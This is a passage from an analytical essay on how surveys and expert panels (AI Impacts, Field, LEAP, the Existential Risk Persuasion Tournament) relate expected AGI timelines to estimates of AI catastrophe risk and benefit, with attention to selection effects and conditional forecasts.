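The average risk estimate falls by ten points with each ten-year step to a later date, and the correlation across all eight people is −0.60. If only the four people with dates of 2030 and 2040 attend a meeting, the average still falls by ten points from the earlier date to the later one. But the correlation among the four is only −0.32, because their dates vary less and their other disagreements are as large as before. The summit's dates were closely bunched, which probably weakened the correlation there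 too.

Selection can also create a link where none exists. Take nine people who hold every combination of three AGI dates (2030, 2045 and 2060) and three risk estimates (5%, 25% and 45%), so that dates and risk estimates are uncorrelated. Suppose people attend a meeting only if the problem seems pressing to them. All three people who expect AGI in 2030 come, along with the two who expect it in 2045 and put the risk at 25% or 45%, and the one who expects it in 2060 and puts the risk at 45%. Among these six attendees the correlation is +0.5. Those with later dates are more worried on average, but only because the less worried people with later dates stayed at home.

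Both effects would hide a link between expecting AGI early and thinking it high-risk, so the link could be stronger among people in general than it was at the summit. But if the organisers invited mostly people who think AGI is both near and very dangerous, plus a few sceptics who reject both ideas, the link would be stronger at the summit than elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the 59 answers which happened.

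The level of concern a survey finds can depend enormously on who takes it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median AI researcher had answered 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the two surveys. But much of the gap must come from who chose to attend the talk. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were far less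 concerned, with a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

The AI Impacts surveys avoid the worst of this problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. They offered each participant $50, and 15% of the people they reached took part.

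Apart from the extinction questions, respondents were asked how good or bad HLMI's long-run effects on humanity would be, assuming it will exist at some point. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

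These answers are estimates of conditional risk, so an earlier expected date for HLMI does not automatically raise them. If researchers had thought that earlier arrival made HLMI more dangerous, and nothing else had changed, the estimates should have risen. Either most researchers did not think this, or they did but other news reassured them, or the 2023 respondents differed from the earlier ones.

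The last possibility deserves some weight, because Grace and colleagues did not follow the same people from 2022 to 2023, and only 559 people answered the question in 2022, compared with 2,704 in 2023. They also added four venues in 2023, although researchers from the two original venues gave answers much like everyone else's. The fall does not clearly show growing optimism, because the average probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both went down slightly.

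The opposite pattern appeared between 2016 and 2022. The 50% date for HLMI moved by only a year, from 2061 to 2060, but researchers' median probability of extremely good outcomes halved, from 20% to 10%. After 2022, their HLMI dates changed, but their typical level of concern did not.

These surveys are now best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI now does expert-level work in mathematics.

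#### The missing correlation

Grace and colleagues do not report a correlation between individual respondents' dates and their risk estimates, but they do compare regions. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and their median answer to the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. When asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, however, the Asian-educated researchers gave extremely bad outcomes the same median probability as the North American-educated researchers, 5%, and gave extremely good outcomes a higher one, 15% against 10%. They may have expected AI to have larger effects of every kind, which would not imply a specific link between early dates and high risk. A difference between regional averages also may not reflect how individuals' beliefs about timing and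 risk are related.

The individual answers are public, so anyone can check them. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski and open-source code that others can use for their own analyses. More than 1,700 respondents forecast HLMI, and nearly everyone answered the question about its long-run effects. A correlation from a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±0.05, compared with about ±0.25 at the summit.

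It would be better to calculate a separate correlation for each format of the timing question, because the format strongly affected the dates people gave. Grace and colleagues assigned the two formats at random, so combining the groups would add a large difference in dates unrelated to people's beliefs, which would weaken any correlation.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed the results as coming soon.

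#### Who answered

A 15% response rate could easily bias the survey's results, and critics have suspected bias in both directions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

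Grace's reply to people like Dietterich is that few respondents can have quit the survey because of the extinction questions. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. I think many readers will be more persuaded by the evidence from respondents who had hardly considered the subject.

Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject, and their median answer was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

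The bias would also have to be large to make this concern rare among researchers. Suppose 40% of respondents see at least a 10% risk of something like extinction. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts estimated that if people who worry about AI had been three times as likely to answer as people who don't, the true figure would be a little under 20%. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausible because the survey's invitation mentioned only progress in AI.

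### Forecasters with short timelines

People who follow AI forecasting closely tend to give much earlier dates than the researchers did. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to predict how AI would progress during 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but few had more than five years. The forecasters used the AI Impacts definition of HLMI.

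| Group | Date of survey | 50% date for HLMI or AGI | Share who put the risk at about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | 38% |
| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 | About three-quarters |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 2033 | At least three-quarters |

For the first two groups, risk means extremely bad outcomes if HLMI exists, while for the summit it means extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

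The two groups with early dates are also the two with high risk estimates, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and these differ in much more than their dates. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI forecasting, or attend a summit on existential risk, have often read the same arguments for short timelines and for high risk, so they could have picked up both beliefs without inferring one from the other.

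The AI Digest survey also allows a test of whether people with short timelines understand AI better, which would be a reason to take their fears more seriously. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, using their predictions for five benchmarks related to AI research. The group with shorter timelines had an average score of −0.014 and the other group 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39), so the result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

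It is also weak evidence about which group is right about HLMI. Forecasters with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes work hard. According to Epoch AI, this point is a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for much longer timelines.

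The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also underestimated how soon one specific danger would grow, even though they were far more worried about AI than most AI researchers. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high, which it did.

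### Risk and preferred pace

Grace and colleagues' question about which pace of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic drew these answers in 2023:

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). But 80% chose the current speed or close to it, and most of those who wanted a big change wanted much faster progress.

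One reason for this is that respondents who saw a risk of extremely bad outcomes often had high hopes too. More than half of all respondents thought that extremely bad outcomes were at least 5% likely. About 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. A researcher who expects AI either to transform medicine or to kill everyone has a reason to hurry and a reason to wait, and their risk estimate alone isn't enough to show which is stronger.

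The pace people prefer also depends on whether they think a delay would reduce the danger or only postpone it. Grace and colleagues' published results do not break down the answers on pace by risk estimate, so they can't show how common each view is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to connecting the two. Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when people *should* build it rather than when it would arrive. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

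Respondents' preferred pace was closely related to their beliefs about danger. People who wanted AGI sooner tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with the last statement averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Field describes two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. These respondents' preferred pace seems to depend heavily on whether they think AI can be controlled.

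The survey is less informative about when respondents expect AGI. The closest item was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with. Agreement correlated strongly with other beliefs about AI safety, but the statement combines a view about timing with a view about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 and worries about it now would have to disagree, and so would someone who expects it in 2030 and welcomes it.

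Differences between professions also complicate the picture:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers disagreed with both statements much more than anyone else did, which by itself would produce a correlation across the whole sample. People in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to dismiss AGI as far away but slightly more inclined to think the risks overstated, which is the opposite pattern. The differences between academics and industry are small, and safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, perhaps ten people.

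#### Does familiarity with the arguments make people worry?

Field puts more weight on knowledge in explaining the disagreement, and suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

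The correlation is about as weak as the one from the summit, and the opposite explanation fits it equally well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. Some contained warnings about advanced technology, and one was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A short passage can't teach someone the whole subject, but if unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main thing keeping people from worrying, the warnings might have had a clearer effect.

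The Harvard audience further complicates Field's explanation. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the subject before the talk and how much risk they saw at that point. Selection may also explain this, since newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than those who don't. After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the average estimate rose by six points. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. By the end, the people who had heard the most beforehand tended to see less risk than the others.

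Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Still, the relationship between knowledge and worry depends on whom researchers ask and when, and a correlation between views of timing and risk could vary just as much.

### The public

Opinion polls seldom ask for probabilities or dates, so they can show how widespread a concern is but usually not how it relates to expected timing. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The polling company YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the statement that July, and Kestin and Soares report that 70% agreed with it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, as did 93% of the audience at Soares's talk when asked before it began.

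Agreement with that sentence is weak evidence of how fast someone wants AI to progress. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it and kept building more capable systems. A voter could likewise want governments to take the danger seriously and still want AI to advance quickly.

People may agree that preventing extinction is a priority when a pollster brings it up, but otherwise think mainly about prices or crime. When pollsters asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 0.6% named computers or advancing technology, according to Epoch AI. The AI Digest forecasters had expected 2%.

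More immediate effects are easier for people to imagine. In a 2023 Gallup poll that Grace and colleagues cite, 75% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of registered voters that year, the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. Yet the AI researchers, who had far more experience of AI than either group of voters, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

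These polls are three years old, and they did not ask the same people all three of when AGI would arrive, how dangerous it would be and how fast they wanted progress to go. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks members of the public, experts and superforecasters about AGI timelines, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the same three groups' forecasts of catastrophe.

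## Expert forecasts of harm and benefit under slow and rapid progress

Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimate the same outcome twice, once assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and once assuming that it progresses rapidly. Their answers come closer to showing whether they think an earlier arrival of AGI would be more dangerous. Surveys that collect one AGI date and one risk estimate from each person can't show this. In 2026 LEAP used this method first for catastrophes and then for benefits.

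### The panel and the two scenarios

LEAP started in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any profession, but its members also did not come together out of concern about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

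In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. It can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cancer treatments by itself. A moderate scenario lies between them. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

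When one person answers for both scenarios, their views on how hard AI is to control, or on what counts as a disaster, affect both answers. Comparing those two answers is therefore a much better way to learn what effect they think speed has than comparing two people's answers, such as Ruth's and Omar's in the earlier example. Lifland's 2022 question about five arrival periods allowed the same kind of comparison, but LEAP surveyed a much larger and more varied group.

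The scenarios don't isolate the date of AGI, though. In the rapid scenario, very capable AI arrives early, by 2030, and also develops quickly from where AI was in 2025. Someone who fears sudden change but doesn't mind an early date would give the same pattern of answers as someone who fears the early date itself.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. These figures differ from P(doom) because the definition includes disasters that humanity would survive and leaves out a future in which people lose control to AI but stay alive.

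The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert forecasts for the two scenarios. The figures with no scenario come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario multiplies the median risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the two later dates. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

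Part of the gap could arise even if nobody thought early AGI was more dangerous, because a world with slow progress until 2030 might not get AGI before 2100, and without AGI there can be no catastrophe from it. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If AGI were certain in the rapid scenario and equally dangerous whenever it came, the chance of AGI by 2100 in the slow scenario would have to be only 20% to bring the risk down from 10% to 2%. Yet in the previous wave the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Both numbers can be right only if the slow scenario has at most a 25% chance of happening and AGI is practically certain otherwise. Slow progress also leaves fewer years before 2100 in which powerful AI could do damage, which explains some more of the gap. The rest presumably reflects what the forecasters wrote about having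 too little time.

In the table's rapid scenario, the median risk estimate rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by another five between 2050 and 2100. The experts therefore seem to expect the danger to continue for decades after AI overtakes people, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, rather than to fall mainly during the transition to very capable AI around 2030. Delaying AI would postpone this danger, but would remove it only if people used the extra time to learn how to live with such systems safely.

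LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk they forecast to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a high share thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share thought other dangers were large in their own right.

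These shares suggest that the risk from causes other than AI is about five percentage points in both scenarios. In the rapid scenario, subtracting 10% from 15% leaves about five points. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about five. These figures are approximate because medians and median shares need not add up. McAleese hoped that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from its other dangers. If LEAP's experts expected much protection of that kind, the risk from other causes should be visibly lower in the rapid scenario.

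#### Smaller harms

Experts also forecast more of the less extreme harms if AI progress is rapid. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, mostly because AI helps criminals deceive people. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no scenario given, the experts expected that number to stay at about two until 2040. In the rapid scenario, they gave roughly a 25% chance that it reaches four or more, because AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

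The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not resolve the forecast question, because the models had already been released, but it supports the forecasters who expected governments to intervene before a catastrophe.

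### Forecasts of benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results of Wave 10, the latest wave the institute has reported. It ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the possible benefits of AI progress.

The clearest forecast benefit was a fall in deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because people die of these diseases largely due to poverty and weak health systems. Others thought AI could reduce deaths by reducing poverty.

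US life expectancy is now 79. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. For comparison with that ten-year difference, Americans gained 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Many forecasters expected richer Americans to benefit more.

Economic growth in the advanced economies has averaged about 2% a year for two decades. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected 5% in 2050, fast enough to double an economy in about 14 years instead of 35. The experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, above the 4.4% of 2025 but no higher than their growth in the 2000s. Some forecasters feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of their usual route to development. A separate forecasting study of economists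 covers growth in more detail.

The forecasters still did not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the world average in 2025 was 5.44. Most median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the scenario, and none was above 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the average had hardly changed during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also thought that the new wealth would reach too few people, or that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

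The benefits can be valuable even if the ladder score stays flat, because the ladder measures how the living rate their lives, and much of the forecast benefit is people staying alive. Someone who would have died of malaria and instead lives to report a 5 has gained a great deal, but their answer slightly lowers the world average.

### Comparing the deaths

The two waves allow a rough comparison because both include deaths. On the harm side, rapid progress raises the median risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people at today's population. The extra eight percentage points therefore amount to at least about 66 million expected deaths (0.08 × 820 million).

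In the forecasts, the three diseases kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 under rapid progress than under slow progress. If that gap stayed the same from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 58 million deaths.

The totals are close, but small changes in the assumptions change their order. If the gap in disease deaths grows steadily from zero in 2030, the benefit rises to 69 million lives, because another 11.5 million are saved before 2050. If the gap instead closes steadily after 2050 as the slow-progress world catches up, the benefit after 2050 is only 29 million lives.

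The much larger uncertainties come from what the two totals leave out. The harm figure is a minimum. If every catastrophe killed everyone, the extra risk would mean about 656 million expected deaths, ten times that minimum, not counting people who would have been born later.

The benefit figure omits nearly everything, including cancer, heart disease and old age. Suppose each victim of a catastrophe loses 40 years of life. The minimum of 66 million deaths would then mean losing about 2.6 billion years of life, or four months for each person now alive. Even if every catastrophe killed everyone, the expected loss would be a little over three years per person. The experts expect rapid progress to add ten years to life expectancy in the US by 2100. If most of the world gained even half of that, early enough to help people alive today, the benefit to those people would exceed the harm. But many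 of them will be dead by 2100, and the forecasts don't show how much of the gain would reach them. Formal models of the trade-off have to make assumptions about this, and about how much weight to give people not yet born.

#### Medians

Expected deaths also depend on the average probability, but LEAP published medians. If a minority of LEAP's experts gave very high estimates, as a minority did in Grace and colleagues' survey, expected deaths could be well above 66 million. The average estimates of the benefits might also be higher than the medians.

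Subtracting one median from another causes a further problem. Take three invented experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Ben | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Chloe | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 1 point |

The medians for the two scenarios are the same as LEAP's and differ by eight points, but two of the three experts think that speed hardly matters. Judging by their written reasons, most of LEAP's forecasters probably did give a higher figure for the rapid scenario. We would need their individual answers to know how much higher the typical forecaster went.

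### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Even if the experts are right about both scenarios, slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the problem with an election. The Democrats might win in 2026 because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and the economy might then stay bad. A correct forecast would link their win to a bad economy in 2027, even though the win did no harm.

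The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine that the danger depends only on whether the leading countries are in an intense race, and not on speed. The risk of catastrophe is 11% if they race and 1% if they don't. Racing also speeds AI up, so that 90% of the worlds with rapid progress have a race, compared with 10% of the worlds with slow progress. The forecasts come out as follows:

risk if progress is rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

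risk if progress is slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These numbers equal LEAP's medians for 2100, but in this example a government that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

The forecasts could also understate how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce risk. Progress might be slow because a war has destroyed chip factories, and such a war would make the world dangerous for other reasons. The forecast risk under slow progress would then be higher than the risk in a peaceful world that had chosen to go slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress, which seems right. Its forecasters gave a causal reason, that people need time to adapt, so at least some of the eight points probably reflects the effect they expect from speed itself.

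A better question would hold more circumstances fixed. Forecasters could estimate the risk under rapid and slow progress with a race, then again without one, to see whether speed still mattered. But each added yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of cases, so ten produce 1,024. Alexander notes that this is far too many for a person, but that an AI forecaster could handle them at a somewhat higher cost. To find out whether AI can make causal forecasts, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what effect it has, which is impossible in the real world.

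AI forecasters, like human ones, associate faster AI progress with more danger. The Forecasting Research Institute combines forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 were roughly two to three times the experts'. Each model also predicted how capable the best AI would be in six months, measured by an index of many benchmarks. When the models assumed capability at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

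This adds little independent support. The models learned from what people have written about AI risk, and AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year before Alexander wrote. The models also disagree, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### How likely the rapid scenario is

Calculating an overall risk from the conditional forecasts requires knowing how likely each scenario is. LEAP's first wave seemed to provide these probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one.

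Critics then noticed that LEAP had asked what *percentage of panellists* would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The answer can differ a lot from a person's own probability for the scenario, which LEAP had not asked for. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. They should then expect a share of 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). If they trust the panel less, the share moves further from 20%.

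The institute asked about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a vote count gives a definite answer against which to score each forecaster. It nevertheless accepted the criticism and corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but we still don't know which question each respondent meant to answer. At least one superforecaster answered the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too. The later question about AGI largely avoids this problem by asking for the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree, although it still depends on how the panel judges.

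The critics also objected to the scenarios. One thought the slow scenario was wildly optimistic and gave its capabilities less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2030. An author of the paper replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Forecasters who disagree this much about what AI can already do are imagining different amounts of change when they assume "slow progress".

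#### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI has since moved faster than the panel expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared LEAP's forecasts, including his own as a panellist, with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
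| A Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves one or substantially helps | OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one in September 2026 |
| Software tasks AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

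Some experts were further off than others. A quarter of them had given the Millennium Prize forecast a probability above 81%, and another quarter had given it less than 30%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But in the slow scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, and that is already false in mathematics.

The forecasters' average estimates of AI's effect on society have also risen modestly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveying the same people repeatedly can separate real changes of belief from noise, which surveying a new sample each year cannot. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.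 Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of participants moved by no more than a point. The eighth wave closed in May 2026, four months before OpenAI published the Millennium Prize solution.

Each conditional forecast already assumes a speed of progress, so faster progress than expected changes how much weight to give each forecast but doesn't refute any of them. Someone who accepted the panel's figures and then became sure of the rapid scenario would raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. They would also have to raise their forecasts for health and growth. But they might reasonably trust the figures less, because forecasters who misjudged how quickly AI would improve at mathematics may also have misjudged what a world with such AI is like.

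### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP's three groups expect AI to improve at different speeds, so their answers can also be compared across groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results below. The second row comes from the ninth wave and the others from the eighth. A major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
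|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The groups come in the same order in every row. Superforecasters expect the fastest progress, give major harm the highest probability, and are the most positive about AI. The public expects the slowest progress and the least harm but is the least positive. Across these groups, expecting faster progress goes with expecting more harm and having a better opinion of AI. Three groups are too few to establish a general rule, and their order doesn't show whether the pattern holds among individuals within each group.

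Those two expectations are compatible. Fifty deaths is the scale of a plane crash, and people who expect more plane crashes by 2050 can still think aviation does more good than harm. Forecasters thought major harm was most likely to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which become more likely as AI does more useful work. Someone who expects AI to be everywhere will therefore expect both more accidents and more benefits than someone who expects it to remain a minor tool.

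This explains why the public gives harm a lower probability, but not why the public is less positive overall. Part of the reason may be that the public is less likely to expect AI to improve people's thinking. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Similarly, 58% of experts but only 37% of the public thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions, and slightly more of the public expected people to get worse at this than better. Expected effects on relationships probably don't explain the difference, since 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

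## Studies of what causes disagreement about AI risk

LEAP's superforecasters expect faster AI progress than the public does, and more harm from it, but a comparison between groups can't show whether one belief causes the other. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried a more direct method, having people who disagree about the risk debate each other and look for facts that would bring their views closer. If they disagree about risk only because they disagree about timing, they should agree about risk once they know the timing.

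### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers took part. The rules rewarded participants for forecasting accurately and for writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

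Participants first answered 59 forecasting questions about long-run risks on their own. They then discussed the questions online in groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after a second round of debate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on this.

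*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the results for AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Different AI timelines are unlikely to explain all of this gap. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the difference was largest for AI. When someone expects AGI to arrive has no obvious effect on how much they worry about nuclear war.

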